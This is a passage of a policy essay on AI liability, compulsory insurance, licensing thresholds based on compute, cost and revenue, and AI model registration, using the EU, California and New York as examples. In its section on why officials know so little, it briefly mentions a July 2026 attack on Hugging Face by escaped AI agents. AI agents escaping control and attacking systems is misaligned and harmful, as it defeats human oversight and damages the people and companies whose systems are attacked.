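Trout's proposal is meant to deal with developers that can't pay. It copies the rules for nuclear power. Frontier developers would be liable for the worst AI accidents, including near misses that could easily have become catastrophes. Liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so they could claim only from the developer and not from its suppliers or customers. It would also be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance to cover it.

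In terms of Shavell's model, compulsory insurance raises y, the amount a company can pay in damages. If Tern has $10 billion of its own and $100 billion of cover, victims of the $100 billion disaster can collect in full. Tern also has to pay a premium for the risk every year, even if it thinks its model is perfectly safe.

Insurers would have reason to watch developers closely, since there have been too few AI catastrophes for them to set prices from past claims. Nuclear insurers in the United States regularly send engineers to inspect reactors. An insurance mutual also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body. According to Trout, the institute once got a power company's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by showing their board and the government regulator warnings that the company had ignored.

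The nuclear comparison is less helpful on whether insurance could replace a licence. American power reactors also need licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so their safety record can't show how safe they would be with insurance alone. Trout doesn't claim that insurance could fully replace regulation, and expects governments to cover losses that private insurers can't.

Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. If that is right, the cap does little harm to safety, but victims of a $1 trillion disaster would still get only a fifth of their losses from the scheme.

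Compulsory insurance is also a kind of licence. If Tern can't operate without cover, an insurer that turns it down blocks its model. Trout expects insurers to pool their money to cover risks this large, so Tern may have no other insurer to turn to. An insurer would lose a premium by wrongly refusing Tern but could lose billions by wrongly accepting it, so it might well be more cautious than a government would.

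Competition between developers adds a further difficulty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do all the intellectual work that people do. The winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster ruins both. Suppose whoever releases first has a 10% chance of causing the disaster. If one developer holds back, its rival goes ahead and the 10% chance remains. The expected damage is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the developer's decision, however large the disaster would be.

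Liability can change this, because Tern avoids it by holding back. In Tan's model, liability has to reach the combined loss of both players to remove the incentive to release too early. Tan accepts that no court could collect after an event that ended humanity, but he argues that the threat could still deter Tern, because Tern can't tell in advance whether it would survive a failure and have to pay. However, Tern would ignore any part of the liability that it and its insurer couldn't pay, and the combined loss in Tan's model would be far larger than either could afford. The model also relies on the rival taking the same risk whatever Tern does. If Tern is much more careful than its rival, or if a licence holds both of them back, the size of the disaster matters again.

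### A test for one item

The arguments so far can go into a single sum for one model or component. Requiring a licence for it is worthwhile if the following is above zero:

Net benefit = p·s·(1 − r)·H − (1 − p)·f·V − D − c

The first part is the harm that the licence prevents. Here p is the chance that the item is dangerous, s is the share of dangerous items that the review catches, and r is the share of harm that the developer's own caution, insurers or defences elsewhere would avert anyway. H is the harm that a dangerous item would do minus the good it would have done, because blocking it prevents both.

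The terms after that are costs. The chance that the item is safe is 1 − p, f is the share of safe items that the authority refuses, and V is the value lost with each refusal. D is the cost of the delay, and c is the cost of the review.

All the numbers in this table are invented. They are there to show how the sum behaves.

| Input | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that it is dangerous | 1% | 1 in a million |
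| s, share of dangers caught | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r, share of harm averted anyway | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| H, net harm if dangerous | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| f, wrongful refusal rate | 1% | 1% |
| V, value if safe | $10 billion | $1 million |
| D, cost of delay | $100 million | $10,000 |
| c, cost of review | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Net benefit** | **+$199 million** | **−$2.02 million** |

For the strong model, the licence prevents $400 million of harm on average (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $100 billion). Wrongful refusals cost $99 million, delay costs $100 million and the review costs $2 million, which leaves a net benefit of $199 million.

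That result depends heavily on how often the authority wrongly refuses safe models. If it refuses 5% of them instead of 1%, refusals cost $495 million and the licence loses $197 million. The licence breaks even at about 3%. Review costs only $2 million, so an authority that saved money on reviewers and made more mistakes as a result would lose far more than it saved.

A licence also adds less when liability and insurance work better. If Trout's scheme raised r from 0.2 to 0.6, the harm left for the licence to prevent would fall by half, to $200 million. The licence would then lose $1 million, even with wrongful refusals at 1%.

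Reviewing the weak model prevents $400 of harm on average and costs the authority $2 million. Even a free review would lose money, since refusals and delay would cost about $20,000.

If there are 1,000 models, ten strong and 990 weak, licensing only the strong ones gains $1.99 billion. Licensing all 1,000 also loses about $2 billion on the weak ones, leaving the public some $9 million worse off than with no licensing. Lemley makes the same point about patents, with the important difference that here the few strong models are checked carefully before release instead of in court.

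A registration duty is easier to justify, because it makes f zero and D close to zero. But it would prevent less harm, since a filing helps only if someone acts on it. If s falls to 0.05, a filing would prevent $40 million of expected harm for the strong model and $40 for the weak one. A form that takes a lawyer an afternoon would therefore be well worth requiring for the strong model, but would cost more than it saves for the weak one.

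### The numbers nobody has

An authority could learn c and D from experience and roughly estimate V from what customers pay. The other inputs are much harder to measure, and the answer depends on them.

The licence's value depends on p, the chance that the strong model is dangerous. If p is 0.1% instead of 1%, the licence loses $162 million instead of gaining $199 million. We won't be able to tell which figure is right by counting disasters for a long time. If 100 strong models came out, the chance that none of them was dangerous would be 37% if p were 1% and 90% if p were 0.1%, so 100 models without a disaster would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

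H has no obvious upper limit. The weak model fails the test partly because it could do only $1 billion of harm. If H were about $5 trillion, the model would pass, even though the chance of danger would still be one in a million. Anyone willing to imagine a large enough catastrophe could therefore justify licensing almost anything. The sensible response is to keep H small unless someone can credibly explain how a weak model could do that much damage.

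The calculation also leaves out competing models, so when a model has a close rival, it overstates both the benefits lost and the harm prevented by refusing a license.

A stricter authority can usually raise s, the share of dangers it catches, but f, the share of safe models it wrongly refuses, is likely to rise as well. If a tougher review of the strong model catches 80% of dangers instead of 50%, and wrongly refuses 5% of safe models instead of 1%, it prevents $640 million of harm, but its net benefit falls from $199 million to $43 million. The public would be worse off under the tougher review, even though the authority would look better after every disaster.

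Wrongful refusals are especially hard to count because no one can observe whether an unreleased model would have been harmless. Frakes and Wasserman got around a similar problem with drug patents. Companies almost always apply for these in Europe as well as in the United States, so the researchers used the European Patent Office's decision on the same invention as a second opinion. When American examiners were promoted and given less time for review, the share of their secondary drug patents that the European office also allowed fell by about ten percentage points. Two AI authorities could separately review some of the same models to learn how often they disagree, though they might still not know which of them was right.

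## Whether the few important items can be identified in advance

In the invented market of 1,000 models, licensing only the ten strong ones gained $1.99 billion, on the assumption that the authority knew which ten they were. A real authority needs a threshold it can measure before any harm occurs, and that threshold will misclassify some models. With the same numbers, missing a strong model forgoes $199 million and licensing a weak one wastes about $2 million, so it would be worth licensing 90 weak models to catch one more strong one. Real models near the frontier are worth much more than the weak ones in that example, so delaying them costs more and the acceptable ratio would be lower.

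### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, both use 10²⁶. Tern's model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵, would exceed the EU threshold but not the state ones. Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the figures in four of them. Two would ban training Tern's model, and two would allow it under a licence or monitoring.

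The main advantage of compute is that Tern knows the figure before training starts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) treats compute as a first filter because it correlates with capability and is easier to measure than any other input to a model.

However, outsiders often have to guess how much compute a model was trained with. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it can't rule out. Where developers published too little, it often estimated compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly place it above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A regulator would need to see developers' own records.

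Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶), have estimates above the American threshold of 10²⁶. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is estimated at 6.4 × 10²⁵. Some flagship models have no estimate, but the threshold would probably have missed most of the leading models of early 2025.

Ranking models by training compute can also misjudge which are most capable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI thinks it was probably below even the EU's lower threshold. Conversely, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as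 GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

A developer near the threshold can also choose which computation to count. Suppose one spends 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating artificial text for the model to learn from. It exceeds the American threshold only if generating the text counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same problem for runs that crash and restart, and for experiments that fail. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's law settles part of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

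### How many models the lines will cover

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because chips improve and budgets grow. To forecast how many, Kumar and Manning used data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They projected that the world's AI computing would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a compromise between a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They assumed that 40% of this computing would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% into training models for release in 2027 and 2028.

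They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the historical proportions. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest usually take about 90% of the compute. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew models at random until the compute ran out and counted how many were above each line.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimated how many other models would come close to it.

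| Models covered | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵, Kumar and Manning | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶, Kumar and Manning | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁶, Epoch AI | 10 | about 30 | 80 | – |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year, Kumar and Manning | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

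The figures are medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. Epoch AI expects more than 200 models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030, and its scenarios range from about 60 to about 500.

Comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the difference between a fixed threshold and a relative one, because the fixed-threshold rows are running totals and the last row counts only new models. Subtracting the previous year's median from each year's gives about 48 new models above 10²⁵ in 2028, and 34 above 10²⁶. In 2026 the 10²⁶ threshold would add about 17 models, hardly more than the relative threshold. A register has to include every model in the running total, but a licensing authority's workload depends mainly on the number of new models.

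These forecasts are hard to assess so far. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within Kumar and Manning's ranges, but that is a fairly easy test because they built their model with data from those years. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models. That is already within Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025, and the 22 uncertain models could raise the count to 55. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the EU line within months, which roughly fits the 32 new ones that the medians imply for 2026. There is too little public information to check either forecast for the 10²⁶ line.

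Both forecasts probably undercount the models a law would cover. The database leaves out many smaller models, and Epoch AI counts each training run once, so DeepSeek's R1 and the V3 model it was built on are a single entry. A law that treated every substantial modification as a new model would cover many more.

The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed its duties would fall on only 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, as its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. It hadn't committed to doing so when Bertuzzi wrote, but it now describes the threshold as under review. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes, the National Law Review notes.

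The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of users or its access to tools. This could bring in a model like o1-mini, but it also means that a developer can no longer tell in advance whether its model will be covered.

### A line that moves with the frontier

Under the relative threshold that Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Staffing would be easier if this covered a steady 14 to 16 models a year, though the true number could be anywhere from 6 to 35.

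But the line can move for reasons unrelated to danger. By Epoch AI's estimates, the release of Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would then have been exempt, and so would Tern's. If the largest model were trained in secret, the regulator would set the line too low.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast has three models above 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028, which would put the relative threshold above 10²⁷. A new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would then be exempt, though better training methods would probably make it more capable than a 2025 model trained with the same amount of compute. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen doesn't depend on how much larger other models have become. A relative threshold makes more sense for dangers that depend on a model being ahead of the others, such as attacks that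 only the newest models can carry out and older ones can't detect.

### Spending and revenue

Some bills have defined covered models by training cost as well as compute. The final version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at a compute cost of over $100 million. The cost threshold was meant to keep the law from covering small developers as compute got cheaper.

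However, a fixed sum buys a stronger model every year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year and that better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. At those rates, $100 million would buy about 900 times as much effective compute after five years. A model just under a $100 million threshold in 2030 would be far more capable than one just over it in 2025.

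Developers could also stay under a cost threshold by shifting spending to work that it doesn't count. New York's 2025 text counted only the final training run, priced at average US cloud rates. The standard price stops a company with its own data centres from claiming an unusually low cost. But a developer could spend $300 million on experiments and $90 million on the final run and still fall under the $100 million threshold. Transformer reports that AI companies spend heavily on experiments.

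California and New York now use revenue to decide which developers above 10²⁶ FLOP have the heavier duties. The threshold is $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates, so a developer can't avoid those duties by splitting itself up. Accountants can check revenue easily, and the test spares small companies a lot of paperwork. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A start-up could train a very capable model with investors' money before it sold anything, and a developer that gives its weights away may never earn $500 million. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Tern earns $900 million a year but avoids the heavier duties because its model is below 10²⁶ FLOP.

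### Testing for dangerous abilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety policies that require stronger security and tighter release controls once a model reaches certain capabilities, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. A law could also base its requirements on capabilities, which would cover a small model that turned out to be good at hacking and could exempt a large one that wasn't.

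The result comes too late for a duty that starts before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They also warn that developers would have a reason not to look for these properties. If Tern tests its model carefully for biological knowledge and finds some, it has to apply for a licence, while a rival that never ran the test can continue without one.

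Testing millions of models would be unreasonable, so a government would need a way to decide which ones to test. It could use a compute threshold, under which models above 10²⁵ FLOP might have to take the tests and only those with worrying results would need a licence. This system would make fewer mistakes about large models than compute alone, but it would still miss any dangerous model below the threshold.

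### How a weak-looking model becomes strong

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. To address this, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, and any model that a developer distilled from one of these at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

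This clause applied less widely than it seemed to. The duties fell only on a "large developer", meaning one that had already spent over $100 million on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have made a "frontier model" under the law but had no duties. The clause mostly affected large companies that distilled small versions of their own models.

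According to Mondaq, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's amended text keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it, and adds the revenue test. It drops the $100 million cost test and the distillation clause, so only a small model's own compute now seems to count, even if the model was trained on a large model's answers.

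Adding later training to the compute total that regulators watch doesn't help much when that training uses little compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If someone fine-tuned Tern's model on virology papers, the model could gain a dangerous skill while its total rose only from 3.60 × 10²⁵ to 3.63 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

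Developers can also combine models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with one model that is a skilled agent but has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they could be a serious danger. The company could also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each below the regulatory threshold.

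Finally, a user can give a model more computing power when running it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that none covers this. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb from other researchers that halving training compute and doubling run-time compute leaves performance unchanged. If that held over a wide range, which is doubtful, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using ten times as much compute on each answer. The developer could not count that extra compute in advance, because whoever runs the model decides how much to use.

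### Whether cheap models catch up

A rule for the top few models is most useful if they stay well ahead of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues, who work at MIT, argue that they won't. They compare a leading developer, which multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both train on the same kind of data and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The comparison uses *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

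loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective training compute. Loss can't fall below 1.7, and each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of whatever remains above that floor. The leader therefore gains less and less from each doubling.

Suppose both start with $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP. The leader's effective compute then grows 14-fold a year and the meek developer's 3.9-fold. By this formula, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years, the leader spends about $336 million on a training run, and the gap has shrunk to 0.09. With an older version of the formula, the gap takes about ten years to peak, so the timing of the peak is much less certain than the eventual narrowing.

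The argument depends on some large assumptions. Companies don't share all their best methods, so a developer with $1,000 may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. The formula also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, but leading developers increasingly use reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether the result holds for these methods.

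Gundlach and colleagues' own data are mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run were catching up with the best models on a test of academic knowledge. But when the researchers used the number of weights as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, narrows the conclusion. It proves that under these growth assumptions the gap always closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, but can last forever on a measure without one, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish. In the earlier example of an attack on a power company's network, a modest lead on each step became an enormous one over 100 steps.

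So the answer probably differs from one danger to another. If a harm needs only a fixed amount of skill, cheap models will eventually have enough of it, and licensing the leading models only delays the harm. Fogelson and colleagues note that open-weight models have often matched the best closed ones in less than a year. In the earlier example, a licence prevented $400 million of harm. Suppose that harm would have been spread evenly over ten years, and unlicensed models catch up after one. The licence then prevents only $40 million of harm, and its net gain of $199 million becomes a net loss of $161 million.

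The delay is worth more if people use it to prepare. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) suggests regulating large companies while their lead is big, so that they can work out safety procedures before everyone has similar models. It says governments may then have to regulate data, algorithms and new research instead. The top models could stay important for much longer in contests where the stronger side wins, as in many between hackers and defenders.

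### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurements by regulating the developer. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to this year. The rule could apply to all of the company's models, including small ones and those it uses only internally. It could also address dangers that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

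Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and regulators often supervise the whole institution. Medicines change slowly, so regulators can approve them one at a time. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, and expect that list to change much less often than the list of leading models.

A spending threshold would still need updating. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A threshold that only the leading developers exceed one year could cover many smaller companies a few years later. Developers could also stay under the threshold by relabeling research as product work, or by dividing it among related companies if the law didn't add their spending together.

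The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may not stay inside large companies. If Tern publishes its weights, the rule covers Tern but not the people who fine-tune the model afterwards. If the meek-models argument is right for some dangerous skill, models from developers that spend far less than $1 billion will eventually have that skill too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models have some role, and suggest that a model could trigger duties that cover the whole company. California and New York already do something similar by combining a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the developer. A government could also cover anyone who crosses either a compute threshold or a spending threshold, which would include a little-known company that trained one very large model. That rule would still miss a start-up that distils someone else's model for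 $6 million.

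## The case for and against mandatory registration

A badly placed threshold does far less damage when it triggers registration than when it triggers licensing, because a harmless model above the threshold can still go on sale on schedule. But registration still needs to be justified, since forms that nobody reads burden developers with no benefit.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, made the case early. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly founded a technology publisher. Two later works, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) and Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), fill in the details. The argument has four premises:

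1. A government can't judge the risk from models it knows nothing about.
2. Developers won't reveal enough unless the law requires them to.
3. Filing costs developers little.
4. What officials learn from the filings improves later decisions, including decisions to leave developers alone.

Someone who doubts that AI is very dangerous could accept all four. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks the idea is ridiculous. Hadfield wants governments to collect evidence before deciding whom to believe. Test results from every leading developer might narrow the dispute, but a list of training runs won't settle it.

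### Why officials know so little

A regulator worried about a new car can buy one and crash-test it. Hadfield points out that outsiders could usually examine earlier technologies in some such way, because companies sold products that anyone could take apart, and built them on physics, chemistry or biology that anyone could study. Frontier models are much harder to examine. Universities can't afford to train one, the methods are trade secrets, and even the developers can't reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do. An official can type questions into a chatbot, but she can't see which filters shaped the answer, how often real users ask such questions, or whether the developer changed the model the next day.

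Government officials know least about models that a company uses only internally. Yet both the 2023 proposal and the 2024 one require registration only from deployment, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before the government learned of it. That seems a serious gap in a scheme meant to keep officials informed.

There is less evidence that developers won't reveal enough voluntarily. New York's legislators found that publishing safety frameworks was already the norm among major developers, but that some disclosed too little or did so inconsistently, according to the New York State Senate's text. They offered no measurements. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, gives a more specific example in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). He says outside researchers investigating the July 2026 attack on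 Hugging Face by escaped AI agents got limited access to company information and only a few days to study it.

This premise was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Frontier developers already publish long reports on their new models, and California and the EU require some disclosure. A register is most useful where those reports are hard to compare, or where a developer will tell a government something it wouldn't tell the public.

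Hadfield and colleagues also expected registration to expose bad actors, because honest companies would register and anyone who refused would attract police attention. But officials can't tell from a register who is missing from it, so they would need another source of information, such as a cloud company's records, a whistleblower or a customer.

### What developers would file

New York's registration form covers companies, unlike the registry proposals, which cover models. Developers of the largest models must file the form by 1 January 2027.

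| | Hadfield | McKernon and colleagues | New York's disclosure statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and training compute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data | Amount, nature and sources | Amount, type and origin | No |
| Design and hardware | Not listed | General description | No |
| Tests, abilities and risks | Tests done, known abilities and risks | Test methods and results, functions | No |
| Security | Not listed | Protection of key components | No |
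| Company details | Not listed | Basic information | Names, addresses, main owners, three contacts |
| When | Before deployment | Before deployment, checked twice a year | Before developing, deploying or operating; renewed every two years |
| Who sees it | Government | Government, with confidentiality | State office, which publishes a list of filers |

Neither registry proposal would give the government a copy of the model. Hadfield and colleagues propose a register that would contain only descriptions of the weights and training data.

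The proposal set the threshold slightly above GPT-4, then the strongest model. Hadfield explains that it was meant to mark where the government's knowledge ended, whether or not danger began there. Such a threshold is easier to justify than one based on danger, because nobody has to show that models above it are harmful. It also has to move over time, because models that were poorly understood in 2023 are familiar by 2026.

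Customers would help with enforcement. The 2023 proposal would make it illegal to use an unregistered model as well as to supply one. Hadfield compares this to employers' duty to check that new workers have permission to work in the country. A bank that wanted to build a model into its software would have to confirm that the model was registered, and a foreign developer that did not register would lose such customers. The check might even run automatically on every request the bank's software sent to the model.

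This works less well for open-weight models, because a company could download one and run it on its own computers, with no supplier to ask for proof. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty should apply to them, partly because she regarded them as too small to count as frontier models. Open-weight models have often caught up with the best closed models in under a year, so a register that ignored them would soon have a large gap.

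Hadfield also proposes a register for AI agents, AI systems that can carry out a long task, such as running an online shop, with little supervision. Someone cheated by the shop needs to know whom to sue. A company registers an address for legal papers so that nobody has to track down its shareholders. Hadfield would similarly have each agent registered to an accountable person or company. This register would have to be public, because its main users would be people seeking redress after dealing with an agent.

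### New York

New York has opened an online portal for registration under the RAISE Act. Large frontier developers, meaning those above the Act's compute and revenue thresholds, have until the Act takes effect to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Tern doesn't have to register, because its model is below the compute threshold.

A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only current owners of at least 50%. The New York State Senate's text also lets the state office require other information on the form, so officials could later add questions about models without a new law.

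For now, officials learn about the models through other duties in the same act. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the office about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also send summaries of any risk assessments they have made of models in internal use. These are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review. The summaries are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and only authorised staff may read them. They are much closer to what Hadfield and colleagues wanted than the registration form is, and they cover the internal models that the registry proposals would miss.

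The penalty for failing to register is small. After a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees the developer owes. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to send a required document and up to $3 million for each later one, and these penalties might also apply to the registration form. A spokesperson declined to tell reporters how the state would act against companies that don't register. McKernon and colleagues wanted fines set as a percentage of revenue. At 1%, a company with $10 billion in revenue would owe $100 million.

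The office also needs staff to read what developers submit, and this capacity may matter more to the register's usefulness than what the form asks for. It made its first full-time hire, a deputy director, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help review developers' safety frameworks and run its own evaluations.

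### The European Union and China

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must notify the Commission within the two-week deadline described earlier. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers under them until 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For the first year, a developer that failed to notify the Commission risked no fine from it.

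The other duty is to enter "high-risk" AI systems in an EU database. The law defines these by their use, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, so a small, simple program can be high-risk while a frontier model is not. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a contact directory, because the safety requirements are elsewhere in the act.

EU lawmakers recently argued over whether developers should have to register AI systems that they have judged not to be high-risk. A developer might reach that judgment because, for instance, the system only does preparatory work for a person who makes the decision. The original AI Act still required the developer to register the system. In 2025 the Commission proposed ending that requirement, a change that Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* welcomed as relief for "a vast number of businesses". The EU's data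 protection authorities objected that it would weaken accountability and public trust, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports. The final law, which came into force on 27 July 2026, kept the requirement but shortened the registration form, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The data protection authorities probably had the better argument. Developers have to write down why they exempted themselves, but regulators who have never heard of a system won't know to ask for the document. With an entry in the database, they at least know that the system exists. It is unclear whether regulators will use these entries. The main safety requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices.

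China started earlier, with rules announced in 2021 and extended in 2022 and 2023. They cover algorithms that generate content or could sway public opinion or mobilise people. According to McKernon and colleagues, the provider must file basic details within ten days of publishing such an algorithm, such as its name, the algorithm's field of use and its own assessment of the risks. The register's main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption. A chatbot with modest abilities but a large audience is therefore a high priority for the register, while a model that could help design a pathogen might be a lower one.

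President Biden's 2023 executive order briefly required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. McKernon and colleagues found that no existing model exceeded that threshold in September 2024, and the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

Governments also keep registers of the AI they use themselves. New York City created one through a mayoral order in 2019 for software that helps city agencies make decisions affecting the public. The first entries gave little more than each tool's name, agency, start date, purpose and general function. The city later added details of the training data, the type of model and whether the tool stored information that could identify people.

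That history suggests that a register can require little information at first and improve later, but it is weak evidence about frontier models. A city can order its own agencies to explain their software, and those agencies have no competitors to fear, whereas a private developer has reasons to reveal as little as the form allows. A city register also lets residents see how their government treats them, while a frontier register is meant to inform officials about a technology they don't control. If a city register failed to interest the public, that would be little evidence on whether specialists could learn from ten confidential filings by the leading AI companies.

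### What filing costs

Hadfield and colleagues said that compliance should be easy for responsible companies, but did not estimate its cost. McKernon and colleagues designed their proposal to keep the cost low. Developers would report only information they already had, and they could register related models as a family and update entries only for the most capable members.

New York State has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act, including computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The act requires large frontier developers to share the running costs of the office that administers it. If the state recovered the full amount in one year through equal payments, each developer would pay about $2.1 million if there were five, or about $1 million if there were ten.

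The paperwork is likely to cost much less than the larger fee. If the form and the quarterly summaries take 400 hours a year of lawyers' and engineers' time at $300 an hour, both of which are guesses, they would cost $120,000 a year, or about a seventeenth of that fee. For a company that has only just passed $500 million in revenue, the fee and the paperwork together would come to about 0.4% of revenue.

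In the net-benefit test used earlier, a filing for the strong model cost $2.2 million and prevented $40 million of expected harm by catching one danger in twenty. It would break even if it caught about one in 360. The test's numbers are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for the filing not to be worthwhile. Filings for weak models would cost far more than the harm they prevented, which is a good reason to exempt small developers from New York's fees.

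Costs can still turn out higher than legislators expect. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers conceded that complying with the AI Act had been a heavier burden than expected, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. They were referring to the rules for high-risk systems in general, of which registration is a small part. But unclear registration forms would also raise developers' costs, and an office that opens with one full-time employee may be slow to explain them.

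### How a filing could change a decision

Registration does not stop anything by itself, so most of a register's benefit has to come through the decisions it informs, such as whether to refuse a licence.

In the earlier test, licensing the strong model lost $197 million on average when reviewers wrongly refused 5% of safe models, but gained $199 million when they wrongly refused 1%. Suppose the filings produce that improvement in the reviewers' judgement.

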